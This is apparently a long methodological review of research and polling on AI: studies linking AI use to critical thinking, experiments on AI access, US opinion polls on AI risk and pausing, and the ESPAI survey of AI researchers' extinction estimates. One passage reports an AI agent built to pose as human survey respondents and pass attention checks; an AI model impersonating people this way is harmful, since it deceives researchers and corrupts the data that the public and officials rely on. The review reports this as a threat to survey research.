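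| Error correlation that would remove the indirect effect | −0.11 | −0.51 |

The published effects imply that 60% of the total effect is indirect, close to the figure from the second table. The first table may use a single question for critical thinking, since the text gives −0.494 as the correlation between AI use and evaluating sources. The last row applies the method of Imai and colleagues. With the first table's figures, a weak unmeasured influence on both offloading and critical thinking could explain the whole indirect effect, while with the second table's figures it would have to be strong.

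The published standard errors are inconsistent with both tables. Adding an overlapping predictor normally makes a coefficient less precise, and an ordinary regression on the second table's correlations would give the direct effect a standard error about 24% larger than the total effect's. Gerlich reports a smaller standard error for the direct effect (0.05) than for the total effect (0.08).

In September 2025, Gerlich's *Correction* (2025) replaced a table that had duplicated another one, and stated that the conclusions were unaffected. The new table analyses how often people do activities that require deep thinking, but its figures for education, gender and residual variation still match those in the table for critical thinking scores, a different outcome. The published distribution of answers to the deep thinking question implies a total sum of squares (a measure of overall variation) of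 about 1,264, which agrees with the new table. The critical thinking table therefore seems to contain results for the wrong variable. It also has no row for AI use, although Gerlich cites it as evidence that scores differ between levels of use.

The deep thinking results are also inconsistent. Education explains about 83% of the variation in answers in the analysis of variance, but a rank-based test of the same relationship implies about 2%. These discrepancies don't prove that the mediation result is wrong, but readers can't reconstruct that result from the published figures.

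The negative correlations could be real without AI having caused them. People who like to weigh evidence may choose to delegate less and so use AI less. Reversing the model's arrows to match gives an indirect effect of −0.36 in the second table, almost as large as the −0.39 in Gerlich's order. Acquiescence can't explain the negative correlations, because people who tend to agree would say both that they rely on AI and that they check sources, which pushes the correlation upwards. A wish to appear thoughtful would push it downwards, because people would play down their dependence and play up their checking.

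Gerlich lists the self-reported measures and possible sample bias as limitations and calls for experiments. *Highly-Cited “AI Erodes Critical Thinking” Study Appears To Be AI Generated Slop*, the University of Maine at Presque Isle's summary of a February 2026 post by Nebu Pookins, criticizes the study for using an unrepresentative sample, measuring self-reported beliefs instead of performance, and asking essentially redundant questions for different constructs. The questionnaire supports all three objections, which don't depend on Pookins's suspicion that AI wrote the paper.

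Later papers sometimes treat self-ratings as measures of performance. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), for example, describes Gerlich's outcome as "critical-thinking performance". Self-ratings and performance can be almost unrelated. In *Understanding Critical Thinking in Generative Artificial Intelligence Use* (2025), 376 people rated how critically they think when using AI and also took the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of puzzles with tempting wrong answers. The self-ratings explained 1% of the variance in test scores, and the slope was slightly negative. The researchers had predicted a positive relationship, and they suggest that the test mainly reflects intelligence and numeracy. The result is therefore evidence against treating self-ratings as a measure of reasoning ability, but it does not prove that they measure nothing.

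Another questionnaire study, *Cognitive offloading through digital tools and its relationship with critical thinking*, found an indirect effect with the opposite sign. University students who offloaded more had more confidence in their own thinking, and that confidence was associated with higher critical thinking scores. The indirect effect was 0.13, with a 95% interval from 0.06 to 0.21. The two studies used different mediators and populations, so both results could be true. But if offloading raises critical thinking through one mediator and lowers it through another, a significant a × b for either one is weak evidence about the overall effect.

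### AI identity, empowerment and cheating

Tarighi Shaayesteh, Memarian Esfahani and Mohit (2025), in *AI Identity, Empowerment, and Mindfulness in Mitigating Unethical AI Use*, surveyed students through a commercial online panel and kept 240 responses, all from people who had used ChatGPT or similar tools. In their model, students who see AI as part of who they are feel more empowered (competent, autonomous and able to make a difference), and empowered students are more willing to use ChatGPT unethically. Mindfulness about technology weakens both links.

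The researchers mention including a marker variable to control for shared method variance, but they report no results for it. They rely on Harman's test, reporting that the first factor explains 21.2% of the variance. That figure comes from a factor analysis with varimax rotation, which spreads the variance so that each factor lines up with one group of questions. The largest group is the mindfulness scale, with ten of the 34 questions. On the published figures, that scale alone accounts for 10 × 0.70 / 34, or about 21%, of the variance. The 21.2% therefore reflects the length of the longest scale, not whether a general factor exists. Without rotation, the published correlations imply a first factor that explains about 41% of the variance, which would still have passed the test.

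A proper marker variable might have supported the paper's conclusion. If the four parts of empowerment are weighted equally, empowerment correlates at 0.50 with AI identity and 0.58 with unethical use, and identity correlates at 0.54 with unethical use. These correlations give an indirect effect of 0.20. Using the marker formula to remove a shared correlation of 0.2 from every pair reduces the effect to 0.13, so a moderate amount of shared method variance would not eliminate it. Mindfulness correlates at only 0.04 with unethical use, which is evidence against strong acquiescence, although respondents' wish to look good could have hidden it.

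A bigger problem is that the model doesn't fit the correlation between identity and unethical use. The hypotheses include no direct effect of identity on unethical use, and the published share of explained variance also points to a model without one. It is 36%, whereas a model with a direct effect would explain at least 42%. Leaving out the direct effect makes the model testable, because identity and unethical use should then correlate at only about 0.50 × 0.58, or 0.29. The actual correlation is 0.54, so empowerment can't fully explain the relationship.

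The causal order is also doubtful. Students who already hand their homework to ChatGPT may come to feel empowered by it and then see it as part of themselves. A model with this reversed order gives an indirect effect of 0.16, about four standard errors from zero. The recommendation that universities teach mindfulness depends on which order is right.

From their Vietnamese survey of business professionals, Pham and colleagues conclude that trust improves decision quality partly through the intention to adopt AI-enabled software. They report coefficients for the two steps, 0.34 and 0.36, but not the indirect effect, which would be their product, 0.12, with a z of about 4. However, the intention questions concern future decisions, whereas the quality questions concern decisions that respondents have already made with such software, so the intentions can't have improved those decisions. A more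 natural reading is that people who were happy with past decisions intend to keep relying on the software. Pham and colleagues acknowledge that people who trust a system may judge their own decisions more favourably, whatever the results.

### Experiments that change access to AI

Experiments can test the first part of Gerlich's claim, that AI use affects critical thinking, because researchers can decide who uses AI. In *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026) randomly assigned 393 people to have a chatbot available in the first third of the task, throughout, only in the final third, or not at all. Half the participants had 10 minutes and half had 30. Everyone read documents that varied in relevance, trustworthiness and viewpoint, and wrote an essay justifying a decision about a civic issue. The researchers scored the essays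 mainly on the number and quality of the arguments.

People who had the chatbot from the start wrote better essays than those who began alone when both had 10 minutes, but worse essays when both had 30. With 30 minutes, the people who started with the chatbot also remembered less of the documents. Extra time greatly helped people who began alone but barely helped the others. AI access can therefore harm critical thinking on a task, as Gerlich's claim implies, but it can also improve it.

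After the task, participants rated their own critical thinking. Essay scores differed between conditions, but these ratings barely did. A questionnaire like Gerlich's might therefore miss a real effect of AI, and the negative correlation it found may come from something else, such as how people see themselves.

The experiment shows how AI access affects one piece of work while people have the chatbot or just after they use it. It doesn't show whether frequent use erodes ability over time. Experiments that take the AI away get closer to answering that. In *Helped by GPT-5, Then Left to Their Own Devices*, Nachez describes three randomised trials with 1,222 participants. People who had practised with GPT-5 solved 57% of problems after losing access to it, compared with 73% for those who had practised without it. The GPT-5 group was also nearly twice as likely to give up.

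*Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026) found the opposite for undergraduates learning about an unfamiliar topic. Students with access to AI scored 0.27 standard deviations higher on a knowledge test taken without it, and the advantage remained a week later. According to *Metacognitive Scaffolds Create Productive Friction for AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (2026), large field studies of students mostly found that AI improved homework and harmed closed-book exam results. The same review cites exceptions, including a study in which people who practised writing cover letters with AI later wrote better ones unaided, and tools with guardrails that reversed the harm. There is therefore much better evidence for a loss of skill than Gerlich's questionnaire alone, but the loss depends on how people use AI.

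These experiments don't establish the second part of the claim, that offloading is the reason. That would require changing how much people offload while keeping the rest of their AI use the same. *Metacognitive disengagement and knowledge innovation quality in human–AI collaboration* gives a plausible reason to expect such a mechanism, because people who no longer filter information or draft content themselves have less of their own thinking to monitor. But an experiment that randomised AI assistance and only measured offloading couldn't confirm it, since the link from offloading to the outcome would still be a correlation, as Bullock, Green and Ha warned. Measuring people on several occasions doesn't fully solve this either. *Not all cognitive offloading is equal* surveyed people three times and still cautions that its indirect associations don't establish causal mediation, partly because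 it had no baseline measures of the mediators and outcomes.

Zhi and colleagues came closer by making some participants work alone for the first 20 of 30 minutes, which limited what they could hand over to the chatbot. These participants wrote better essays than people who had the chatbot from the start, as the offloading explanation predicts. But they also had less time with the chatbot and read the documents before seeing its answers, so its opinion may have influenced them less.

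No comparable experiment tests the claim about AI identity. Giving students access to ChatGPT would show whether access increases cheating, but not whether seeing AI as part of oneself does. To test that, a researcher would have to change how much students see AI as part of themselves without changing how much they use it, then check their submitted work for misuse instead of asking them about it.

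## Polls of the general public

Opinion polls mostly estimate levels, such as how many people worry about AI. Common method bias mainly distorts relations between answers, so it matters less here than in the trust and adoption studies. The bigger risks are question wording, answer options and how pollsters find respondents. US polls from 2026 differ in all three, and comparing them gives a rough idea of how much each one matters.

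### Six surveys of random samples

Roser compared five surveys with probability samples. The table lists them with a poll by the Associated Press-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research (AP-NORC). *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) summarises the AP-NORC poll. The Pew, Gallup and Annenberg figures come from *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026), *Americans Cool Toward AI* (Gallup, 2026) and *Artificial Intelligence* (Annenberg Public Policy Center, 2026), respectively.

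| Pollster, dates in 2026 | Adults and mode | Subject of the question | Negative answer | Middle answer | Positive answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew, 22–28 June | 3,488, random panel | How "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" makes people feel | 52% more concerned than excited | 37% equally concerned and excited | 9% more excited than concerned |
| Gallup, 4–11 May | 3,270, random panel, web | Whether AI does more harm or good | 39% more harm than good | 52% equal amounts | 9% more good than harm |
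| Annenberg, 16 June–19 July | 1,320, random panel, mostly online | Impact of AI on the US over the next 10 years | 39% somewhat or very negative | 35% equal | 18% somewhat or very positive |
| Quinnipiac, 24–27 September | 1,202, telephone | Effect of AI on people's day-to-day lives | 53% more harm than good | None offered | 34% more good than harm |
| AP-NORC, 24–28 September | 2,140, random panel, online and telephone | Pace of AI development in the US | 64% too fast | 27% about right | 8% too slow |
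| Ipsos, 9–13 October | 2,545, random panel | Whether AI is good or bad for society | 17% extremely bad | Not comparable | 2% extremely good |

The Ipsos row shows only the two ends of the scale. Roser used Quinnipiac's March poll, which had almost the same result (55% to 34%). The 27% for AP-NORC comes from Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026), an Associated Press story on the poll.

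More people gave negative answers than positive ones in all six surveys, which differ in wording, mode and pollster, so the finding that Americans are more negative than positive about AI holds. But the size of the gap varies a lot. The ratio of more than five to one that Roser mentions comes from Pew's question, while Annenberg's ratio is about two to one and Quinnipiac's is about 1.6 to one.

### What the answer options change

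Much of that variation depends on whether people can choose a middle answer. Gallup offered one in May, and 52% chose it. Quinnipiac asked a similar question in March without one. If the two samples held the same opinions, removing the middle answer would have moved 16 points to "more harm", 25 points to "more good" and 11 points to no opinion. That would mean the people in the middle lean slightly towards AI, so offering a middle answer makes the public look more hostile. The comparison is rough, because Quinnipiac asked about people's own daily lives and Gallup asked about AI in general.

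Another question without a middle answer had a similar result. The Washington Times (2026) reports an NBC News survey of 1,000 registered voters, in which 57% thought the costs of AI outweighed the benefits and 34% thought the opposite. The share of Americans counted as positive about AI, 9% or 34%, thus depends mostly on the answers offered.

The share who are "concerned" also varies. In late March, 80% of Quinnipiac's respondents were very or somewhat concerned about AI, according to Texas Scorecard's *Poll Finds Americans Are Increasingly Opposed to Data Center Construction* (2026). About a week later, YouGov (2026) gave 1,099 adult citizens a list of feelings about advances in AI and asked them to tick all that applied; 47% ticked "concerned" and 54% ticked "cautious". Pew's 52% counts only people who are more concerned than excited. In the Quinnipiac poll, 35% were excited, so at least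 15% were both concerned and excited.

Offering "not sure" seems to distort results less. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports a February survey in which 63% chose "too quickly", 19% the right pace, 2% "too slowly" and 16% "not sure". In AP-NORC's September survey, 64% said too quickly, 27% the right pace and 8% too slowly. Pew's unsure 16% would apparently have chosen one of the two less worried answers. The claim that about two-thirds of Americans think AI is advancing too quickly is therefore fairly safe, at least for random samples.

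"AI" is also a broad subject. Annenberg asked about its effects in 13 areas. In medical research, 57% expected a positive impact and 16% a negative one, while for personal privacy and data security, 6% expected a positive impact and 69% a negative one. Respondents who rated everything negatively out of general pessimism, or who agreed with every item, would not produce such a difference. The negative majority reflects opinion of AI as a whole, not the strong support for its use in medical research.

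### Concern, probability and priority

Roser restated Quinnipiac's 73% "concerned" as a belief that AI could threaten human survival. In a September poll for Politico, Public First asked more directly about this belief, using a question about how big a chance there is that advanced AI could destroy humanity. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) reports that about two-thirds of more than 2,000 adults put the chance at "moderate" or higher, while 22% thought it very small or nonexistent. Roser's statement is therefore probably true, but the evidence for it comes from Politico's question, not Quinnipiac's.

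Statements about fear go beyond what either question asked. International Business Times' *Almost Three In Four of Americans Fear AI Could Threaten Human Survival* (2026) applies the word to the 73%, but nearly half of those people were only "somewhat concerned". The Politico poll asked about chances and did not measure fear, yet Landymore's headline uses "terrified" and Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) uses "fear". The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) keeps to what the question asked.

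People who have never thought about the matter tend to choose the middle of a scale. This headline's count of worried people includes them because it includes everyone who answered "moderate." Pew's middle answer counts for neither side.

Questions that ask whether extinction is likely give lower figures, and they disagree with one another.

| What the question measured | Poll | Share |
|---|---|---|
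| Concern about a threat to human survival | Quinnipiac, September 2026 | 73% |
| At least a "moderate" chance that AI destroys humanity | Politico, September 2026 | About 66% |
| Somewhat or very likely that AI destroys humanity | Yahoo News/YouGov, October 2025 | 53% |
| Likely that humanity goes extinct because of AI | The Argument, May–June 2026 | 27% |
| "Almost certain" that AI could destroy humanity | Politico, September 2026 | 17% |
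| AI among the two most important issues | The Argument, May–June 2026 | 6% |

The 53% comes from SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026), which describes a survey of 1,770 adults. The 27% comes from The Argument, an online magazine that polled registered voters. Registered voters differ somewhat from all adults, but that difference could hardly halve the figure, and nothing suggests that Americans became less worried in the eight months between the polls. Most of the gap probably comes from wording, answer options and the samples. A substantial minority of Americans, and perhaps half, will call AI extinction likely when asked, but neither figure is precise enough to show that most expect it.

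Jain reports that 25% of voters both thought AI was likely to cause human extinction and left AI out of their top two issues. Combined with the likelihood figure, this means that about 2% of voters thought extinction likely and ranked AI in their top two, or roughly 7% of the believers. Among everyone else, about 5% ranked AI in their top two. Thinking that AI will probably end humanity therefore hardly changes whether people treat it as an important political issue. Some may think politics can't do anything about it. But if people believed extinction was likely in the way they believe their rent is going up, we would expect a much larger difference.

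AP-NORC found that about eight in ten adults think it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. This is compatible with the 6% in The Argument's poll, because AP-NORC's respondents rated each goal separately and could call all of them very important, whereas The Argument's respondents had to leave some issues out. Separate ratings are more useful to an official who wants to know whether voters would welcome an AI safety law, but a candidate deciding what to campaign on needs a poll that makes respondents choose between issues.

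### Stopping, slowing and banning

Support for halting AI ranges from 30% to 82%, depending on the alternatives on offer.

| Poll | What respondents could choose | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac, September 2026 | One of four options on pace | 30% stop until safety can be evaluated, 47% slow down |
| Politico, September 2026 | Pause development, or continue because of the benefits | 48% pause |
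| Future of Life Institute, 2025 | Support or oppose an immediate pause until safety is proven | Just under two-thirds support |
| Data for Progress, September 2026 | Agree or disagree with a bill to pause AI and ban superintelligence | More than two-thirds agree |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | Agree or disagree that companies must prove they can control smarter-than-human AI before they build it | 82% agree |

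Future of Life Institute (2025) is a report by an advocacy group that has called for a pause. Common Dreams describes the Data for Progress poll, which asked more than 1,300 likely voters about a bill proposed by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar. The last row comes from the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026).

The question in the first row offers a milder option than a pause, and nearly half of respondents choose it. When the only alternative to a pause is to keep building, some people who would rather slow down choose the pause, which is why Politico's figure is 18 points higher than Quinnipiac's. Even more of them support a bill when the question offers no alternative. These results are compatible if a pause is the first choice of about three in ten Americans and acceptable to between half and two-thirds. Nearly three-quarters of respondents to the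 Future of Life Institute's survey also supported slow, heavily regulated development, so at least a third must have supported both that and a pause.

The 30% is the best estimate of how many people want AI development to stop, and the 77% who chose either stopping or slowing down is the best estimate of how many want it restrained. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) also concluded that month that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it.

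Pollsters not tied to a campaign also find that about 80% of respondents prefer caution to speed. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports that eight in ten voters in a Fox News poll favoured a careful approach, while two in ten preferred rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China. In a poll of 2,123 adults described in AURN News' *Most Americans Say AI Is Advancing Too Quickly* (2025), 77% wanted companies to "take AI creation slowly and get it right the first time". Few people would object to getting something right, so these answers reveal little about what respondents would give up for it. Quinnipiac's question included a cost, and 81% still put safety ahead of staying at the forefront of innovation, while 14% chose innovation. The preference for caution therefore holds when the question is worded fairly, though it is easy to accept a cost stated only in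 the abstract.

The polls above don't support the claim, in a memo by the consumer advocacy group Public Citizen (2026), that voters in both parties "overwhelmingly oppose AI's development and deployment". Only three in ten want to stop AI development, and in the NBC survey 46% of voters viewed AI negatively. The memo's other main claim, that voters want regulation, is much better supported. Quinnipiac found that 86% would require companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development. In the Annenberg survey, 68% said the government had done "too little" to regulate AI, rather than "too much" or "about the right amount".

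Polls by different firms vary in date, mode and sample as well as wording, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of wording. A split-ballot experiment does, by giving random halves of one sample different versions of a question. In 2023 YouGov asked about a pause on certain kinds of AI development under more than one framing, and support ranged from 58% to 61%. All the versions described a pause, so the small range doesn't show how adding an option to slow down would affect the results. In the election experiment by Jungherr and colleagues, a text about AI deceiving voters raised support for a temporary ban by 9 points, half the gap between Politico's figure and Quinnipiac's. Opening an AI poll with a list of dangers could plausibly raise support by as much.

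### Agreement, sponsors and unsettled opinions

The AI Policy Institute's 82% support for a halt to smarter-than-human AI was the lowest result among three agree-or-disagree statements. The institute also reported that 86% agreed that the most powerful systems should have a guaranteed off switch, and 84% that Congress should address the risk of losing control of AI. An off switch is a modest technical requirement, while a halt would shut down the main project of several large companies, yet support for the halt was only four points lower. Respondents may have reacted to the statements' shared theme that humans should stay in control, without weighing each policy.

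Acquiescence explains some of this agreement but probably not much, and a lack of alternatives seems to matter more. In a survey the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) reported in July, 49.5% disagreed that it would be wrong to create AI whatever the potential benefits, and 46.2% disagreed that humanity should not have the power to create AI. Americans clearly don't agree with every cautious-sounding statement about AI. The opposite pair of statements in the AIMS survey also pointed to a mild lean towards agreement.

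Sponsors influence results mainly by choosing what to ask. Demand Progress' *2025 Nationwide Online Generational Survey of (n2000) Adults* (2025) asked whether AI "could be used in ways that are dangerous", and gave nuclear weapons and blackmail as examples. Only 63% answered yes, while 17% answered no and 20% were unsure. A year later, the share who told Quinnipiac they were concerned about human survival was 10 points higher, although anyone who worries about extinction should also accept that AI could be dangerous. Opinion may have shifted over the year, but the "unsure" option probably accounts for part of the difference. A leading question from a campaign group can therefore produce a lower number than a neutral one from a university.

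Many people also lack a settled opinion. In the March Quinnipiac University Poll (2026), 53% said they knew "just some" or "hardly anything" about AI. Gallup reports that 70% call themselves somewhat or extremely knowledgeable, which is another case where the answer options matter. In Annenberg's survey, 30% were unsure how AI would affect US competition with China and 26% were unsure how it would affect household utility costs, but only 8% were unsure about its overall impact on the country.

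Annenberg provides the best evidence on how firm these opinions are, because it interviewed 1,241 people twice, about four months apart. On AI's overall impact, 12% were unsure or refused to answer at least once. Among the 1,089 who took a position both times, the two answers correlated at 0.64. If opinions are roughly normally distributed, this implies that about a third of the people who expected a negative impact in one interview would give a different answer in the other. The opinions were almost as stable as reports of how often people had used AI, a factual matter, which correlated at 0.66. The differences between interviews reflect both real changes and noise in answering.

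Individual changes largely cancelled out in the totals. The share expecting a negative impact went from 42% to 39%, with a 95% interval for the change of −7 to +2 points. A national percentage can therefore be reliable even when many respondents would answer differently next time. It can also change quickly when an issue becomes concrete, as when opposition to new data centres in the respondent's area rose from 49% to 61% over the same four months.

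### Opt-in panels and automated respondents

Polls on the pace of AI show how much recruitment can matter. Pew and AP-NORC, using random panels, found 63% and 64% choosing "too fast" seven months apart. YouGov (2026), whose panel is opt-in, found 71% in a survey from 9 to 11 May. In April, Public First found only 44%, according to Viral Trends Report's *Americans uneasy with AI, crypto even as they spend big on midterms* (2026). Fox News found about 60% among registered voters, though it asked about the use of AI, not its development. The two random panels differ by one point, while the other polls differ by up to 27. Wording must account for some of the spread, but the earlier comparison of Prolific and Ipsos respondents found significant differences with identical questions, so recruitment can shift the answers by itself.

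Automated respondents are a newer threat to opt-in panels. Sean Westwood built an AI agent that answers online questionnaires while posing as a person of a given age, income and education. In *The potential existential threat of large language models to online survey research* (2025), Westwood reported that the agent passed 99.8% of 6,000 attention checks, which are questions meant to catch careless respondents. In seven national polls before the 2024 US election, between 10 and 52 responses from such an agent would have been enough to change which candidate was ahead. The experiment did not measure how common these agents are in real surveys, and *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* is more reassuring on that question.

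The effect on a percentage follows from

reported share = (1 − f) × share among real people + f × share among automated respondents

where f is the fraction of responses that are automated. If f is 5% and 64% of real people think AI is too fast, the poll will report between 61% and 66%, whatever the automated respondents answer. That matters in a close election but not for a finding of 64% against 8%. To turn 27% into 53%, as in the two likelihood polls, more than a third of the responses would have to be automated, and every one of them would have to call extinction likely. Automated respondents therefore can't plausibly explain the large disagreements between AI polls.

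AI agents posing as respondents could distort small differences, such as a three-point change between two waves of an opt-in poll, if their number grew between the waves. Attention checks no longer offer much protection. AIPI weights its respondents partly by whether they pass such checks, which presumably gives an agent that always passes more weight than a distracted human. Random panels are safer because most recruit by mail from randomly chosen addresses, so nobody can sign up a thousand invented people, though a real member could still let a chatbot answer. For now, Quinnipiac's live telephone interviews avoid the problem almost entirely.

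### Trends since 2021

Three pollsters have repeated a general question about AI, and they disagree about the recent trend.

| Year | Pew: more concerned than excited | Gallup: more harm than good | Quinnipiac: more harm than good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 37% | – | – |
| 2022 | 38% | – | – |
| 2023 | 52% | 40% | – |
| 2025 | 50% | 31% | 44% (April) |
| 2026 | 52% | 39% | 55% (March), 53% (September) |

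Bloomberg's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) emphasised the rise in Quinnipiac's figures, which was 11 points in less than a year. That is too large to be sampling error, and Gallup's figure rose 8 points over a similar period. But Gallup's rise only returned its figure to the 2023 level after an earlier fall, and Pew's figure has barely moved in three years.

Americans are clearly more worried about AI than in 2021, but the claim that they are steadily turning against it fits only the last year or so, and only two of the three series. The early increase in Pew's series may partly reflect a change in wording. Roser notes that Pew's 2021 question defined the technology and called it "artificial intelligence computer programs", whereas the current one just says "artificial intelligence (AI)". Concern jumped between 2022 and 2023, rising by 13 to 16 points in every age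 group. ChatGPT's release in late 2022 is the obvious explanation, but the shorter wording may have contributed if Pew adopted it at that time.

The trend among young adults is much more certain. Since 2024, the share of adults under 30 who are more concerned than excited about AI has risen from 39% to 55% in Pew's surveys, and the share who think AI does more harm than good has risen from 27% to 47% in Gallup's. Pew's total stayed flat because concern among people aged 50 to 64 fell from 56% to 47% over the same two years. More people also expect AI to reduce the number of US jobs. Pew found that 71% expect this over the next 20 years, up from 64% in 2024, and Gallup found that 79% expect it over the next 10 years, up from 75%.

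In September, AI researchers publicly warned of human extinction, and leaders of AI companies called for a slowdown. Responses to Quinnipiac's harm question showed no effect, with the figure at 55% in March and 53% at the end of September. The series has no earlier result for the more specific question about human survival, so the 73% can't show whether the warnings changed anyone's mind.

### Party differences

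In 2021 and 2023, Republicans were about 15 points more likely than Democrats to be more concerned than excited about AI, but the parties were level by 2025, according to Tech Brew's *Republicans and Democrats agree on one thing* (2025). In 2026, Democrats are the more concerned party.

| Question, 2026 | Democrats | Republicans | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited (Pew, June) | 56% | 49% | 7 |
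| Negative impact on the US (Annenberg, June–July) | 41% | 36% | 5 |
| AI advancing too quickly (YouGov, May–June) | 71% | 66% | 5 |
| Guaranteed off switch (AI Policy Institute, June) | 88% | 83% | 5 |
| Government has done too little (Annenberg, June–July) | 80% | 58% | 22 |
| AI developing too fast (AP-NORC, September) | 76% | 54% | 22 |
| Risks of AI "very serious" (YouGov, September) | 53% | 29% | 24 |

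The final row comes from YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026). Democrats lead on all seven questions, and on the question Pew has repeated, a Republican lead of about 15 points has become a Democratic lead of 7, so the reversal is real. A single small gap is weaker evidence. Given Annenberg's design effect (a measure of how much weighting reduces precision) and the size of its two party groups, the 95% margin of error on the difference between them is about 7 points, so its 5-point gap in expected impact could be chance.

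The gap between Republicans and Democrats is small on general feelings about AI and on proposals that nobody argues against, and large on what the government has done. Some of the larger gaps may be recent. On the pace of AI development, the gap was 5 points in YouGov's early summer poll and 22 in AP-NORC's September poll, and by then President Trump had publicly opposed a slowdown. Republicans may have followed him, but these polls can't establish that because they came from different pollsters with different panels. Annenberg asked the same people about regulation twice, and the gap hardly changed, from 24 points in the spring to 22 in the summer.

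## Mass surveys of AI researchers

Many Americans say they know little about AI, so journalists and officials who want a better-informed view often turn to surveys of AI researchers, above all the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI). AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, ran it in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. Its most quoted result, from 2023, is that the median researcher put the chance of AI causing human extinction or a comparable catastrophe at 5%. (The median is the middle answer when all the answers stand in order of size.)

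Common method bias hardly matters when a survey is used to estimate the level of researchers' beliefs rather than correlations between them. Non-response matters a lot, because most of the researchers AI Impacts contacted never replied. It is also unclear whether researchers' numerical answers measure beliefs they held before they were asked.

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* is the organisers' report on the 2023 survey, released as a preprint (Grace, Stewart et al., 2024) and later published in a journal (Grace, Sandkühler et al., 2025). AI Impacts has since published the 2024 results in *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers: uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought*. It calls the 2024 wave the largest survey of AI researchers at the time, although its own 2023 survey had 2,778 respondents. The 2023 answers are now out of date, since they record opinion less than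 a year after ChatGPT's release. But the procedure is very similar in every wave, so most of the strengths and weaknesses of the 2023 survey apply to the others.

### How AI Impacts recruits researchers

The organisers collected the names of people who had published in 2022 at any of six leading venues: the conferences NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI, and the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*. They emailed everyone whose address they could find.

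| Stage, 2023 | People |
|---|---|
| Names collected | About 21,800 |
| Email addresses found | 20,066 |
| Working addresses | 18,459 |
| Opened the survey | 3,270 |
| Answered at least one question | 2,778 |
| Finished | 2,650 |

The response rate was 15% (2,778 of 18,459). The organisers first tested whether payment would raise it by offering $50 to a pilot group of one in twenty addresses and nothing to another group of the same size. The group offered payment responded at a substantially higher rate, so the organisers offered everyone $50 or an equivalent donation for the survey, which took an estimated 16 minutes. They also sent an announcement beforehand and several reminders.

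The emails described the topic only as "the future of AI progress". This was meant to keep people's views on risk from affecting whether they took part. The concealment was incomplete because the emails linked to earlier surveys and showed some of the organisers' names and affiliations.

Each respondent saw only part of the questionnaire, because the software randomly assigned most questions to between 5% and 50% of the sample. The software often gave random groups different wordings of the same question, which makes ESPAI a series of split-ballot experiments. Only 655 people answered a question about extinction within 100 years because most of the other 2,000 had received a different version. On average, 96% of the people who saw an opinion question answered it, and 90% answered the most-skipped one.

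### Four ways to ask about catastrophe

Every respondent received a general question about high-level machine intelligence, which the organisers define as the point when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Respondents assumed it would exist one day and divided 100% among five long-run outcomes, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". Each then received one of three direct questions about the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

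| Question, 2023 | Answers | Median | Mean | Share giving at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances cause it | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI causes it | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| Future AI advances cause it within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |
| General question: impact "extremely bad" | 2,704 | 5% | 9% | 38% |

The mean is much higher than the median because some researchers gave very high numbers. For the question in the first row, half the answers are 5% or lower, so the other half must average between 27% and 32% to produce a mean of 16.2%. "The median researcher says 5%" and "researchers say 16% on average" are both correct, but neither describes a consensus, because the middle half of the answers spans 19 percentage points.

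The second row is inconsistent with the first. If humans lose control of AI and this causes extinction, then AI advances have caused extinction, so the probability in the second row can't exceed the one in the first, yet its median is twice as high. The means differ by 3.2 points, or about 2.7 standard errors, and since the groups were random, a chance difference in who answered is unlikely to explain this. The 2022 survey had a similar gap (20.5% against 15.7%). People often judge a specific story to be more likely than the general category that contains it, and AI researchers apparently do too.

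The last row has the opposite problem, because its mean should be higher than those for the direct questions but is lower, at 9% compared with 14% to 19%. "Extremely bad" outcomes should include extinction and permanent disempowerment along with other disasters, and the question assumes that very powerful AI exists, which should raise the risk. Almost the same people answered both kinds of question, but here they had to divide 100% among five outcomes, which probably left less for the worst one. The table therefore shows roughly that typical answers were 5% to 10% and that 38% to 51% of respondents gave at least 10%, but it doesn't support finer comparisons between causes of catastrophe.

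A harder problem is that the direct questions combine two outcomes, human extinction and permanent disempowerment. A respondent who thinks extinction has a 1% chance and disempowerment a 4% chance will answer 5%, and so will one who puts the whole 5% on extinction. Respondents might also disagree about whether disempowerment includes a future in which people live comfortably while AI systems make every important decision. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, a 2025 response to critics of the survey, Grace concedes that the answers don't show how much probability researchers put on literal extinction, and adds that the share may be low because some respondents wrote about other risks in their comments. The organisers combined the outcomes because they care about any future that is effectively the end of humanity. That is reasonable to measure, but it needs a name that distinguishes it from extinction.

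Press reports often leave out the second outcome, disempowerment. Gizmodo's *Researchers Say There's a 5% Chance That AI Will Cause Human Extinction* says scientists see "a 5% chance that AI will become uncontrollable and wipe out humanity". That sentence also presents a median as a shared opinion and links the 5% to loss of control, although the question about loss of control had a median of 10%.

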